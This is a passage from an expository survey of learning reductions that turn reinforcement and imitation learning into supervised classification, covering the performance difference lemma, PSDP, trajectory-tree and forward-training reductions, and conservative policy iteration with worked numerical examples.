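# Learning reductions from reinforcement and imitation learning to supervised classification

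## What a learning reduction is, and why sequential decisions are hard to reduce

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer, such as medical records with their diagnoses. In reinforcement learning, a program makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation it faces next, and learns only from rewards. Imitation learning also involves a series of decisions, but the program learns from an expert's behaviour. Supervised learning has the best-developed theory of the three, so researchers have long tried to apply it to the other two. A learning reduction does this by converting the harder problem into one or more supervised problems, passing these to an ordinary supervised learner, and turning the learner's answers into a solution to the original problem. A proof bounds the error on the original problem in terms of the learner's error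 on the supervised ones.

Without the proof, the conversion is easy. Any output of a computer is a string of bits, so a program that predicts single bits can in principle predict anything. But the blog post *The State of the Reduction*, signed jl, points out that schemes based only on this observation often work badly, because when many classifiers must all be right, one of them is often wrong. The main question for a reduction for reinforcement learning is how fast such mistakes add up when each decision depends on the earlier ones.

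### Reductions between prediction problems

In classification, the learner receives inputs x, each with a label y from a finite list, and produces a classifier, a rule f that assigns labels to new inputs. The error rate of f is the probability that f(x) differs from y when the pair (x, y) is drawn from a fixed distribution. The problem is called binary if there are two labels and multiclass if there are more. In regression, y is a number, and the usual measure of error is the average squared difference between the prediction and y.

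Cost-sensitive classification allows some mistakes to be worse than others. Each example consists of an input and a list of costs c_1, …, c_k, one for each label, and the learner wants a classifier whose chosen labels have low average cost. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Cost Sensitive Classification* (2018) gives the case of diagnosing a disease from a patient's gene expression profile, where a false "no" endangers the patient's health far more than a false "yes".

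*Error Limiting Reductions Between Classification Tasks* (Beygelzimer, Dani and colleagues, 2005) formally defines a reduction between classification tasks. The reduction may call an oracle, a subroutine that solves the simpler task with some loss ε. Its own loss must then be at most g(ε), where g is a continuous function that never decreases and has g(0) = 0, so a perfect oracle yields a perfect solution. The idea comes from complexity theory, where reductions are usually used to show that a problem is hard, because if A reduces to B and A is intractable, so is B. In machine learning, they are usually used to solve A with tools that already exist for B.

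The reduction from cost-sensitive to binary classification is short enough to give in full for two labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one patient in ten is ill, that missing an ill patient costs 0.9, that alarming a healthy one costs 0.1, and that right answers cost nothing. A classifier that outputs "healthy" every time errs on only 10% of patients, and its average cost is 0.09. The reduction labels each patient with the cheaper answer and attaches a weight w, the difference between the two costs: 0.9 for the ill and 0.1 for the healthy. Then it resamples the data, keeping each example with a probability proportional to its weight. Ill and healthy patients are equally common in what remains, and an ordinary binary learner trains on that. For every classifier f,

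expected cost of f = E[w] × (error rate of f on the resampled data).

This holds because resampling multiplies the probability of each example by w / E[w], so a classifier's error rate on the resampled data equals its weighted error on the original data divided by E[w]. Here E[w] is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The classifier that always outputs "healthy" errs on half the resampled data, and 0.18 × 0.5 recovers its weighted error of 0.09. A classifier that errs on 5% of the resampled data has a weighted error of 0.18 × 0.05 = 0.009.

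*Error-Correcting Tournaments* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Ravikumar, 2009) uses a knock-out tournament to choose among more than two labels. Each match between two labels is a weighted binary problem of the kind just described, with the difference between the labels' costs as the weight. The label that wins the final is the prediction.

Their guarantee bounds regret, which is a predictor's loss minus the smallest loss that any predictor could achieve on the same problem. An error reduction bounds error on the original problem in terms of error on the problem it is reduced to, and a regret reduction does the same for regret. The difference matters whenever the data are noisy. Suppose some ill and some healthy patients have identical records, so no classifier gets below 20% error on the resampled data. The error bound then never falls below 0.18 × 0.20 = 0.036, and we cannot tell from it whether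 the learner is poor or the problem is hard. Regret analysis subtracts the unavoidable loss from both sides of the bound. With two labels, the regret bound follows directly from the identity above, because the identity holds for every f, including the best one. In the tournament with k labels, the cost-sensitive regret is at most k/2 times the average regret of the binary classifiers.

An error reduction is not always a regret reduction. Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Reductions that Really Work*, examine the common one-against-all method, which trains one yes-or-no classifier per label and guesses at random if all of them output "no". Suppose an input has three possible labels with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Each label is more likely wrong than right, so the best possible binary classifiers all output "no", and the random guess is wrong two times in three. Always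 choosing the first label would be wrong only 60% of the time, so the combined predictor has positive regret even though the binary classifiers have none. Replacing the classifiers with squared-loss regressors, which estimate the three probabilities, fixes this problem. The multiclass regret is then at most √(2kr), where k is the number of labels and r is the average regret of the regressors.

Two qualifications apply to everything built on these definitions. First, the minimum in the definition of regret is over all predictors, which, as *Alternative Machine Learning Reductions Definitions* notes, puzzles people used to comparing a learner with the best member of a limited class. Work on sequential problems uses both comparisons, and they are not interchangeable. Second, a reduction is a conditional statement. It does not guarantee that the oracle will do well, and the conversion may itself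 create a problem that the oracle cannot solve. The 2015 paper gives an example in which three classes have the feature values 1, 2 and 3. No linear rule can separate class 2 from the other two, so one-against-all with linear classifiers does badly on data that look easy.

### Decisions in sequence

The standard model of a sequential problem is the Markov decision process. At each step the learner observes a state s and chooses an action a. The environment returns a reward and a next state, and the probabilities of both depend only on s and a. An episode lasts T steps, where T is called the horizon. Counting the step number as part of the state simplifies the notation. A policy π maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. A deterministic policy is therefore formally a classifier whose inputs are states and whose labels are actions.

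Several quantities measure how good a policy is:

- J(π), the value of π, is the expected total reward over an episode in which π makes all the decisions.
- V_π(s) is the expected reward from state s to the end of the episode if π decides from there on.
- Q_π(s, a) is the same, except that the first action is a and π takes over afterwards.
- The advantage A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s) is how much better or worse it is to take a once than to follow π from the start.
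- The state distribution d_π records how often each state comes up, averaged over the T steps, when π makes the decisions.

We compare the learner with an expert policy, π*, which may be optimal or simply that of a competent person. We want to bound the value gap, J(π*) − J(π).

Kakade (2003) observes in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* that when T = 1 the problem is close to an ordinary supervised one, with the state as the input and a cost for each action. With more steps, two difficulties arise.

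The first difficulty is that the learner's actions affect its future inputs. A medical classifier's mistake on one patient doesn't change which patient it sees next, but a driving policy that steers badly soon sees the edge of the road, which may rarely occur in its training data. The policy must therefore perform well on d_π, which depends on π, so changing the policy to fix its mistakes changes the distribution again. The formal definition of a reduction allows for this in that it bounds the final loss by the oracle's loss on whatever distribution the conversion induces, without requiring training and test data to match. But there is no reason to expect the oracle's loss on that distribution to be small unless the training data resemble it.

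The learner also has no label telling it the correct action. After acting, it observes a reward only for the action it took, and the consequences that matter may come much later. Kakade calls such information "partially labeled". If an episode of many steps ends in failure, the data don't show which step caused the failure.

Both also mean that the learner must collect its own training set, which is a further difficulty. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives the example of a row of states with a goal at the right-hand end, where two of the three actions lead left and one leads right. A learner that picks actions at random needs 3(2^n − n − 1) steps on average to reach the goal. For n = 50 that is about 10^15 steps, and until the learner arrives it has no evidence that any action is better than another. *The Role of Environment Access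 in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) names the two burdens of reinforcement learning: exploration, the deliberate gathering of information, and error amplification, the need to allow for one's own future mistakes when deciding now.

### The performance difference lemma

Nearly all the reductions for sequential problems rely on one identity, which expresses the difference in value between two policies as a sum of one-step losses. Each of these looks like a loss in cost-sensitive classification. Kakade and Langford proved the identity for discounted problems, which have no fixed horizon and weight a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, for some γ below 1. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) lists their paper as one of the first to state it. Kakade's thesis has the version for T steps, and the proof takes only a few lines.

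Take any two policies, μ and ν. Let μ run an episode and produce the states and actions s_1, a_1, …, s_T, a_T with rewards r_1, …, r_T, and set V_ν = 0 after the last step. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so J(ν) is the average of V_ν(s_1). Now V_ν(s_1) can be rewritten as a sum in which everything but the first term cancels:

−V_ν(s_1) = Σ_t [ V_ν(s_{t+1}) − V_ν(s_t) ].

Adding the rewards that μ collects gives

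J(μ) − J(ν) = E Σ_t [ r_t + V_ν(s_{t+1}) − V_ν(s_t) ].

Given s_t and a_t, the average of r_t + V_ν(s_{t+1}) is by definition Q_ν(s_t, a_t). Each term is therefore an advantage, and

J(μ) − J(ν) = Σ_t E[ A_ν(s_t, a_t) ], with states and actions from running μ.

Nothing in this requires either policy to be optimal, or the two to be similar. So one may put the learner and the expert in either place. With the learner as μ and the expert as ν, and the sign reversed,

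J(π*) − J(π) = Σ_t E[ V_π*(s_t) − Q_π*(s_t, a_t) ], with states and actions from running π.

This is the first form. It goes through the states that the learner visits and asks what each of the learner's actions would cost if the expert took over immediately afterwards. With the roles exchanged,

J(π*) − J(π) = Σ_t E[ Q_π(s_t, a_t) − V_π(s_t) ], with states and actions from running π*.

The second form goes through the expert's states and, at each one, measures the gain from taking one expert action and then following the learner's policy. The proofs in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026), a paper on training language models, use the lemma in this form.

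A two-step example shows how the forms divide the same gap. The reward is 1 if both actions are right and 0 otherwise. The expert is always right, so J(π*) = 1. The learner errs 10% of the time at each step, so J(π) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the gap is 0.19.

In the first form, a wrong first action loses a reward that the expert would certainly have obtained, so the first step contributes 0.10 × 1 = 0.10. With probability 0.9 the learner gets the first action right, and it then errs 10% of the time at the second step, which contributes 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09. If the first action was wrong, the second can't lose any more reward, so the total is 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19.

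In the second form, a right first action followed by the learner is worth 0.9, and the learner left to itself is worth 0.81, so the first step contributes 0.09. At the second step the expert is on course for certain; the right action there is worth 1 and the learner's own choice 0.9. The sum is 0.09 + 0.10. A first mistake is cheaper in this accounting because the learner might have spoiled the episode anyway. (With T steps and error rate ε the first form gives ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) at step t, and the second form gives the same terms in reverse order.)

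There are two other ways to combine states and futures, and neither gives the right total:

| | Expert's future | Learner's future |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's states | 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |
| Expert's states | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19 |

The discrepancies are small here, but they can be large. Without help, a learner can most easily estimate losses over its own states with its own future. Kakade and Langford call the danger in this "measure mismatch". A policy can have almost no room for improvement on average over the states it visits and still be far from optimal, because it seldom reaches the states where better actions exist. This happens in the long row of states with a distant goal. Recorded demonstrations describe the opposite case, the expert's states with the expert's future. Losses measured this way overstate the gap in the example, but they would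 badly understate it if a wrong first action led to a state from which the expert would recover and the learner would not. This is how the error of behaviour cloning, which is plain classification on recordings, can grow with the square of the horizon.

When the two correct forms are read as cost-sensitive classification, the first has fixed costs, because they depend only on the expert, but its distribution of inputs changes with the learner. In the second, the inputs are fixed and the costs change with the learner. Neither form removes the circularity of sequential learning, so the designer of an algorithm can only choose whether it affects the inputs or the costs. If the expert is optimal, every term of the first form is zero or positive, because no action can beat the expert's when the expert finishes the job. Individual terms of the second form can still be negative, because an action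 that is excellent for someone who knows how to follow it up may be a poor one for a learner who does not.

A worst-case bound avoids the question of whose states to use. For every expert, the gap is at most T times the largest advantage that any action has over the learner in any state. Kakade objects that supervised learning gives no way to control this maximum over all states, because a sample only lets one estimate an average loss under a distribution, though with no dependence on the number of states. Each algorithm must therefore obtain one of the two correct pairs of states and future, or find a substitute for the part it lacks. Running the learner easily provides the learner's states for the first form and the learner's future for the second. The expert's future, which the first form also needs, and the expert's states, which the second needs, are harder to obtain.

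### What the learner may use

Which half a learner can obtain depends on its access to the environment and to an expert. The following list contains the forms of environment access in current use, as set out by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, plus expert labels.

| Access | What the learner may do | What this supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes only | Run any policy from the usual starting point | The learner's states, and its future after the one action it took |
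| Resets (a local simulator) | Return to a state already seen and try another action | The learner's future after each action in turn |
| Simulator (a generative model) | Query the reward and next state for any state and action | The same, also for states that no one has visited |
| Good starting distribution | Begin in a random state from a chosen distribution | A stand-in for the expert's states |
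| Recorded expert labels | Read the expert's actions in the states the expert visited | The expert's states, with one action in each |
| Expert labels on request | Ask what the expert would do in any state the learner reaches | The learner's states, with the expert's choice in each |

The first three rows are ordered from weakest to strongest, because a learner with a simulator can imitate resets, and a learner with resets can run plain episodes. Kakade also considers a weaker setting than any of these, in which the learner has a single run and can never restart.

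A starting distribution helps in a different way, because it carries information about which states matter. How much it helps depends on how well it covers the states the expert visits. If the expert visits no state more than C times as often as the starting distribution produces it, then a non-negative loss that averages ε under the starting distribution averages at most Cε under the expert's distribution. If the starting distribution misses a state that the expert visits, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that a simulator cannot, in general, make up for the lack of such a distribution. Even when a distribution with good coverage exists, a policy-learning method that has only the simulator may need far more samples than that coverage would suggest.

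Both forms of the lemma are about costs, but an expert label identifies only the expert's action. It does not show whether a different action would be harmless or fatal. A reduction that uses only labels therefore needs a separate bound on the cost of a mistake.

Two bounds in terms of the same classification error may therefore require giving the learner very different things. *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, a web page that traces the early literature, lists what the learner must be given for each reduction that has a guarantee. It describes Kakade and Langford's algorithm as a reduction to regression that assumes access to the state distribution of an optimal policy. Langford and Zadrozny's unpublished 2003 reduction, from T-step reinforcement learning to binary classification, assumes a simulator. Their 2005 paper assumes that the learner can consult an optimal policy during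 training.

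## Reducing reinforcement learning to a sequence of classification problems

Between 2003 and 2005, researchers developed three ways to reduce a T-step reinforcement learning problem to T classification problems, one for each step. The learned policy consists of T classifiers, and classifier t chooses the action at step t. A training example for step t needs a state and an evaluation of the actions available there, which depends on the policy followed afterwards. The three reductions get these states and evaluations from different sources, which is why their bounds differ so much.

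### Labels from the best path through a simulated tree

Langford and Zadrozny's unpublished 2003 draft uses a simulator to build trajectory trees, a construction described in Blatt and Hero's *From Weighted Classification to Policy Search* (2005). Each tree begins at a randomly drawn starting state. The method calls the simulator once for every action in that state, then does the same from each resulting state, down to depth T. Every path from the root to a leaf is a possible episode. A deterministic policy follows exactly one path in each tree, so the same set of trees can be used to evaluate any number of policies.

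The reduction finds the path with the highest total reward in each tree. Each state on that path becomes a training example, labeled with the action taken there and weighted by the reward still to come along the path. As Blatt and Hero describe it, the labels depend only on the trees, so the classifiers can be trained in any order.

The bound follows from a short count. Scale the rewards so that each step pays at most 1/T and a whole episode at most 1. While the classifiers agree with the best path, the learner collects everything that path pays. If they first disagree at step t, the learner loses at most the reward that remained, which is no more than (T − t + 1)/T. If every classifier has error rate e on its weighted examples, the average loss is at most

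e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1)/T = (T + 1)e/2,

which is the figure that jl (Langford's initials) gives for this reduction. The comparison so far is with the best paths, but these are on average worth at least as much as an optimal policy, because the optimal policy also follows one path in each tree. In total reward, with up to 1 per step, the bound becomes T(T + 1)e/2. For 20 steps and a 1% error rate that is 2.1 out of a possible 20.

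With two actions and 20 steps, a single trajectory tree takes about 2.1 million simulator calls. Even so, trajectory trees need exponentially fewer calls than the older sparse sampling trees, as Langford and Zadrozny (2005) point out in *Relating Reinforcement Learning Performance to Classification Performance*. Sparse sampling tries each action repeatedly at every node and averages the outcomes, whereas a trajectory tree tries each action once, so a single tree doesn't show whether a high reward came from a good choice or from luck.

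An invented example with a single decision shows how much harm this can do. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.6. A gamble gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, so its average reward is 0.4 and the safe action is better. The gamble succeeded in 40% of the trees, which are labeled "gamble" with weight 1. The other 60% are labeled "safe" with weight 0.6. The total weight is 0.40 for the gamble and 0.36 for the safe action, so the best classifier on these data always chooses the gamble. Its weighted error rate is 0.36/0.76, or 47%, and no classifier can do better, because the state contains no information about how the gamble will turn out. The bound still holds, since it allows a loss of 0.47 and the actual loss is 0.2, but more data would not reduce that loss.

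Langford and Zadrozny acknowledge in their 2005 paper that the tree method works in noisy environments where a near-optimal action is still predictable, but fails in others because the error rate is inherently large. Regret analysis, the usual remedy for noisy labels, does not solve the problem here, because the classifier that always gambles has zero regret on the weighted problem but is still the wrong policy.

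The weights cause part of the problem. Blatt and Hero weight each example by the difference between the actions' rewards instead of by the larger reward. In the example, the gamble then gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the safe action gets 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the classifier correctly chooses the safe action. They prove that for a single step, the policy with the lowest weighted error on a set of trees also has the highest average reward on those trees.

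### Last step first, from a supplied state distribution

Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues, in *Policy search by dynamic programming* (2003), do without the exponential tree by assuming that the learner receives some information in advance. For each step t, someone supplies a distribution μ_t over states that indicates roughly where a good policy would be at that time. Their algorithm, known as PSDP, then works backwards:

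1. Draw states from μ_T, try the actions in each, and train the last classifier to choose the action with the highest reward.
2. Draw states from μ_{T−1}. From each one, try every action and let the last classifier finish the episode. Train the classifier for step T − 1 on the results.
3. Continue back to the first step, always letting the classifiers already trained play out the rest.

With two actions, this is the weighted binary problem of the previous section, where the weight is the estimated difference in future reward between the actions. Any ordinary classification algorithm, such as logistic regression, can be applied to it. The reinforcement learner must be able to start an episode in a chosen state and try more than one action from that state.

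In terms of the performance difference lemma, this procedure evaluates actions at states the expert visits, using the cost of following the learner's policy afterwards. Training backwards keeps the costs at step t fixed, because every later classifier has already been trained.

Bagnell and colleagues state their guarantee for the reward divided by T. For total reward, with each step paying between 0 and 1, it reads

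J(π_ref) − J(π) ≤ Tε + T²d.

The reference policy π_ref can be any sequence of T rules from the policy class, and it need not be optimal. ε is the largest shortfall of any classifier's expected future reward, with states drawn from its own μ_t, relative to that of the best rule in the class. The distance d measures the error in the supplied distributions as the absolute difference between μ_t and the frequency with which π_ref visits each state at step t, summed over states and averaged over steps.

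The second term can be large even when the distance d is small. For T = 100, a distance of 0.001 permits a loss of 10 out of a possible 100, and a distance of 0.01 permits a loss of 100, at which point the bound guarantees nothing. Kakade's thesis shows that the dependence on d is tight in the worst case.

The supplied distribution can contain information that is hard to compute. In many problems the learner sees only part of the state, and finding even an approximately best policy without memory is then NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. But the paper shows that, given the state distribution of the best such policy, PSDP finds an equally good policy in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of observations and T.

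The experiments used much cruder guesses. In a hallway maze where all the middle cells look alike, PSDP with a uniform distribution needed 21 steps in total to reach the goal from every starting cell, against 18 for the best policy with unlimited memory. No fixed deterministic rule reaches the goal from both sides. PSDP's policy does because its classifiers differ from step to step, so the robot first always travels right and later always travels left. A zero-mean Gaussian over the state variables was good enough for PSDP to balance two poles on a simulated cart for 2,000 steps. For a two-legged walking robot, the guess used states from an existing controller's runs, and PSDP's policy incurred 31% less cost per step than that controller. These tasks are small, and the paper doesn't report d for any of them. The results are evidence that a rough guess can suffice, but they don't indicate when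 it will.

PSDP has another advantage that does not depend on the exact distribution. Methods that estimate the value of states and pass the estimates backwards can magnify small errors, because the resulting policy favours states whose values are overestimated. PSDP instead evaluates each action by running the later classifiers, so its bound requires only an average error over μ_t, whereas older analyses needed a worst-case error over all states.

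The algorithm is still used as a component of others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adapts it to inferring a reward function from an expert's behaviour, where the demonstrations are a natural source for the state distribution. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) takes the distribution from policy covers, each a set of policies that together reach the relevant parts of the environment. Given the covers and a reward function, finding a good policy reduces to ordinary regression. Finding the covers is a separate task for the paper's larger algorithms.

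### First step first, with an optimal policy to finish

Langford and Zadrozny's 2005 reduction makes the opposite choice. It takes its states from the learner and leaves the future to an optimal policy π*. The order of training reverses accordingly:

1. At the start of an episode, train a classifier to choose the action with the highest expected total reward, on the assumption that π* makes the remaining T − 1 decisions.
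2. Let that classifier make the first decision. Train another to make the second, on the assumption that π* makes the remaining T − 2.
3. Continue to the last step, with all the earlier classifiers always in place.

To analyse this, let h_t be the hybrid policy that uses the learner's classifiers for the first t steps and π* for the rest. Then h_0 is π* itself and h_T is the finished learner. The regret of classifier t, written ρ_t, is the reward lost by using it at step t in place of π*, with the learner before it and π* after it. That is J(h_{t−1}) − J(h_t). When these differences are added up, every intermediate hybrid appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and what remains is

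J(π*) − J(π) = ρ_1 + ρ_2 + … + ρ_T.

This is an exact equality, the version of the performance difference lemma that pairs the states the learner visits with the expert's future returns. In the earlier two-step example, the hybrids have values 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

Langford and Zadrozny prove their result without the Markov assumption. Their policies read the entire history of observations, actions and rewards, and they define the environment as any rule that assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward given that history. The proof uses only the fact that the hybrids h_{t−1} and h_t behave identically before step t, so they produce the same distribution over histories up to that point. This holds even if the environment has hidden states or slow dynamics.

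The number of states doesn't appear in the result either, because each ρ_t is an average over the histories that the learner encounters, and no step of the proof ranges over all states. Large environments can still be hard, because their complexity may prevent any learner from achieving a small ρ_t.

Each of the T problems is cost-sensitive, with one label per action. To get down to binary classifiers, Langford and Zadrozny apply a further reduction called SECOC, and the result is

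J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 4 Σ_t √( r_t × Σ_a c_t(a) ).

Here r_t is the binary regret at step t, and c_t(a) is the average loss from always taking action a at that step and playing optimally afterwards. The inner sum grows with the number of actions and with the differences between their losses.

The square root loosens the bound considerably. Suppose there are 100 steps and two actions, the wrong action always has a cost of 1, and the binary regret is 0.01 at every step. The bound is then 4 × 100 × 0.1 = 40, and reducing it tenfold would require a hundredfold reduction in regret. The root comes from SECOC, not from making decisions in sequence. With only two actions, one can replace SECOC at each step with the resampling identity of the previous section, and the same binary regret then gives a value gap of 100 × 1 × 0.01 = 1.

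### Why the order of training matters

Training a classifier for one step requires knowing which states the learner will reach and how it will act afterwards, and each training order provides only one of these, so the other must be supplied from outside. Going backwards, the later classifiers are already trained, but the earlier ones are not, so the states have to be drawn from a supplied distribution μ. Langford and Zadrozny remark that if the first classifier then leads to states that μ did not cover, the quality of the later classifiers becomes irrelevant. Going forwards, each classifier trains on the states that the earlier ones lead to, and a mistake at the last step affects only that step. Langford and Zadrozny add that the order also appeared to matter in experiments they did not report.

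The 2005 paper presents the absence of a distance term as an advantage over PSDP, arguing that the state distributions of π and π* can be far apart even when the two policies are equally good. This objection is only partly fair. The distance in Bagnell and colleagues' theorem is between the supplied distribution and the reference policy's state distribution, so a learner is not penalized for taking a different but equally good route. The 2005 result removes the need for someone to supply a distribution, but it requires an optimal policy instead.

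Assuming optimal play afterwards has its own drawback, because the learned policy may not play optimally. Suppose a walker must choose between a mountain ledge, worth 10 to anyone who crosses it safely, and a road worth 9. The trained walker will fall from the ledge three times in ten and receive nothing. The forward method trains the first classifier to choose the ledge, because π* would not fall. That classifier has zero regret, and the later classifiers account for the whole loss of 3. PSDP, given a distribution that covers both routes, would include the trained walker's falls in its estimate, value the ledge at 7, and choose the road. Langford and Zadrozny concede that their construction is not optimal in general, though it is the best for which they could prove a guarantee. They suggest correcting the early classifiers afterwards, either by repeated passes over the steps or by cautiously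 mixing old and new policies, as in conservative policy iteration.

Blatt and Hero's algorithm makes such repeated passes. It updates one classifier at a time with the others held fixed, and prunes the trajectory trees to the branches that the current earlier classifiers choose. It needs neither a supplied distribution nor an optimal policy, although *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis* lists it as requiring an optimal policy. Its guarantee is weaker because the states and the actions that follow both come from the learner, so the per-step losses don't sum to the value gap. The algorithm stops after finitely many updates at a policy that can't be improved on those trees by changing a single step, but changing two steps at once may still give a much better policy.

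### What the 2005 result leaves unsolved

Langford and Zadrozny state that they do not claim "reinforcement learning is classification". Knowing what to predict and predicting it well does not solve temporal credit assignment, the problem of determining which past actions led to a later reward. They compare their analysis to a game of twenty questions in which the person answering may lie a few times, so the designer must choose questions for which a few lies do little damage. The analysis does not address how to obtain the answers. It assumes that the classifiers succeed, and therefore that exploration and the collection of training data have already been handled.

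The paper claims a relation between the difficulty of classification and the "minimum" difficulty of reinforcement learning. A footnote explains that this is only a minimum because the paper does not say how to gain the information that the predictions require. Its authors' project page, *Machine Learning Reductions*, accordingly calls the result "nonconstructive". In *Analysis of Classification-based Policy Iteration Algorithms*, Lazaric, Ghavamzadeh and Munos (2016) name the lack of a practical way to generate training examples as the reduction's main limitation. The criticism is correct, but the decomposition still narrows the task, since small regret on the T classification problems is enough for a good policy, whereas Q-learning involves trying to predict the values of many states and actions.

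The 2005 paper discusses where the training examples might come from. If a person who knows the task can stand in for π*, the work is of order m T² |A|, where m is the number of examples per step and |A| the number of actions. The T² arises because there are T classifiers to train, and for each one the person must guide the machine through up to T further steps. With 1,000 examples per step, 50 steps and four actions, that is roughly ten million guided decisions. A simulator could replace the person by using sparse sampling to compute near-optimal actions, though the paper describes the computation required as extreme. The classifiers would then store the results compactly. If the learner can be reset to the starting point, or has a policy that brings it approximately back there, it could gather the experience itself over many attempts.

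Some problems offer none of these. One example is an agent travelling to a conference in Bonn on its first trip abroad. It is hard to think of any past experience from the same distribution as the decisions it will face.

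## Classifier-based policy iteration and conservative policy iteration

The reductions of 2003 to 2005 train a separate classifier for each step of an episode. Policy iteration, a method from 1960, instead keeps one policy for all steps and improves it in rounds. Each round computes Q_π(s, a) for the current policy π. The next policy is greedy with respect to π, meaning that it takes the action with the highest value in every state. If the values are exact, a greedy action never has a negative advantage, so by the performance difference lemma no round can make the policy worse.

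In large problems, computing Q_π for every state is infeasible. A classifier can learn the greedy action from a sample of states, but it will sometimes choose an action with a negative advantage, and the argument for steady improvement then fails.

### Learning the greedy action from rollouts

Lagoudakis and Parr (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning as Classification*, gave the greedy step to an ordinary classifier. One round of the method works as follows:

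1. Draw a set of states.
2. In each state, try every action, let the current policy play on afterwards, and record the total reward. Each such run is a rollout. Repeat and average.
3. If one action is better than the others with high confidence, add the state to the training set with that action as its label.
4. Train a classifier on these examples and use it as the next policy.

The learner therefore needs resets or a simulator. Lagoudakis and Parr wanted reinforcement learning to benefit from newer classifiers, especially support vector machines, which need less hand-built description of the states. They tested the method on balancing a pendulum and riding a bicycle. In the same year Fern, Yoon and Givan used a similar loop for planning problems, with weighted examples. (Expert iteration later replaced the rollouts with a search procedure.)

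Learning a policy directly makes sense when good behaviour is simpler to describe than the exact value of every action. *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis* lists both of the 2003 methods as "type correct" but without a reduction-style guarantee. They turn reinforcement learning into classification, but nobody had proved a bound on how much classification errors could harm the resulting policy. Langford and Zadrozny write that the methods have the same "non-robust guarantees" as approximate policy iteration.

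Lazaric and colleagues supplied much of the missing analysis. They first changed the classifier's loss so that the loss for a mistake is the difference in value between the best action and the chosen one, as in cost-sensitive classification. An earlier bound by Fern and colleagues grew without limit as the gap in value between the best and second-best actions shrank, even though confusing two nearly equal actions does almost no harm. The new loss removes this problem.

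Their next result assumes that each round uses N states and M rollouts per action, and that the policy class has VC dimension h, a standard measure of how many labellings a class of classifiers can produce. The new policy's loss then exceeds the smallest loss in the class by terms of order √(h/N) and √(h/(MN)), plus a small term for cutting the rollouts short. Since M only appears multiplied by N, a single rollout per action is enough. Random variation in individual rollouts averages out over states, so the best use of a fixed amount of data is many states with one short rollout per action.

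They also follow the errors through the rounds. After K rounds, the gap to an optimal policy is at most

C/(1 − γ)² × (inherent greedy error + sampling error) + 2γ^K R/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor, R is the largest reward, and C measures how well the sampled states cover those that matter. The last term vanishes quickly, so about log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) rounds bring it down to ε. The inherent greedy error is new. For each policy in the class, take the greedy policy with respect to it and ask how closely the class can approximate that; the inherent greedy error is the worst case.

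A richer class does not always reduce this error, because the class must also approximate the greedy versions of the policies it adds. Lazaric and colleagues prove this with an example in which states lie between 0 and 1, one action stays put and the other moves 0.5 to the right. The class contains the policies that are constant on each of an odd number of equal intervals, and the current policy alternates between the two actions from one interval to the next. In the left half, the better action depends on which interval lies 0.5 to the right, and this changes in the middle of each interval. No policy in the class can match that change, however small the intervals are. The problem disappears if rewards and transitions vary smoothly with the state.

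The analysis still doesn't guarantee improvement from one round to the next. The method may keep switching between several policies, each with a bounded loss.

### How a nearly perfect classifier can ruin a policy

An invented two-step task shows what can go wrong. A robot at a junction can go right, which earns a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode, or left into a workshop, where working slowly earns 1 and working fast earns 0. The current policy goes left in 1% of episodes and always works slowly, so its value is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505.

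Rollouts correctly show that going left is worth 1, and the classifier learns to go left. But only 1% of its training episodes reached the workshop, and there it wrongly chooses to work fast. Weighted by how often the current policy visits the workshop, this mistake reduces the estimated gain by 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The advantage of going left at the junction is 1 − 0.505 = 0.495, so the estimated total gain is 0.495 − 0.01 = 0.485. The new policy, however, enters the workshop and makes the mistake every time, so it earns nothing and its value is 0.505 lower than the current policy's.

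Now suppose the robot follows the classifier with probability α at each step and the old policy otherwise. It reaches the workshop with probability p = 0.01 + 0.99α and, once there, works slowly with probability 1 − α, so the mixed policy's value is 0.5 + p(0.5 − α).

| α | Episodes that reach the workshop | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.505 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.544 |
| 0.25 | 26% | 0.564 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.500 |
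| 1 | 100% | 0 |

Any α below about 0.49 improves the policy, even though the classifier is wrong about the workshop. A partial step also improves the next training set. At α = 0.25, the workshop appears 26 times as often as before, so the next classifier is much more likely to classify it correctly. The lecture slides *Conservative Policy Iteration* likewise describe the failure of the full step as an abrupt change in the state distribution that can leave the algorithm oscillating between two policies.

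### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford had already built an algorithm around such partial steps in 2002. It replaces the current policy π with a mixture,

π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′,

which in every state follows a proposed policy π′ with probability α. The algorithm relies on two things from outside. One is a restart distribution μ, from which the learner can draw a starting state whenever it likes. The other is an approximate greedy chooser, a supervised learner that proposes π′.

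Their rewards are discounted, so 1/(1 − γ) replaces the horizon T. They also multiply all values by 1 − γ, so if each reward lies between 0 and R, every value does too, however long the horizon. J_μ(π) is the value of π when episodes start from μ, J_D(π) is its value from the real starting distribution D, and d_{π,μ} is the discounted state distribution of π when it starts from μ.

The policy advantage of π′ over π is

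A = E[ A_π(s, a) ], with s drawn from d_{π,μ} and a from π′.

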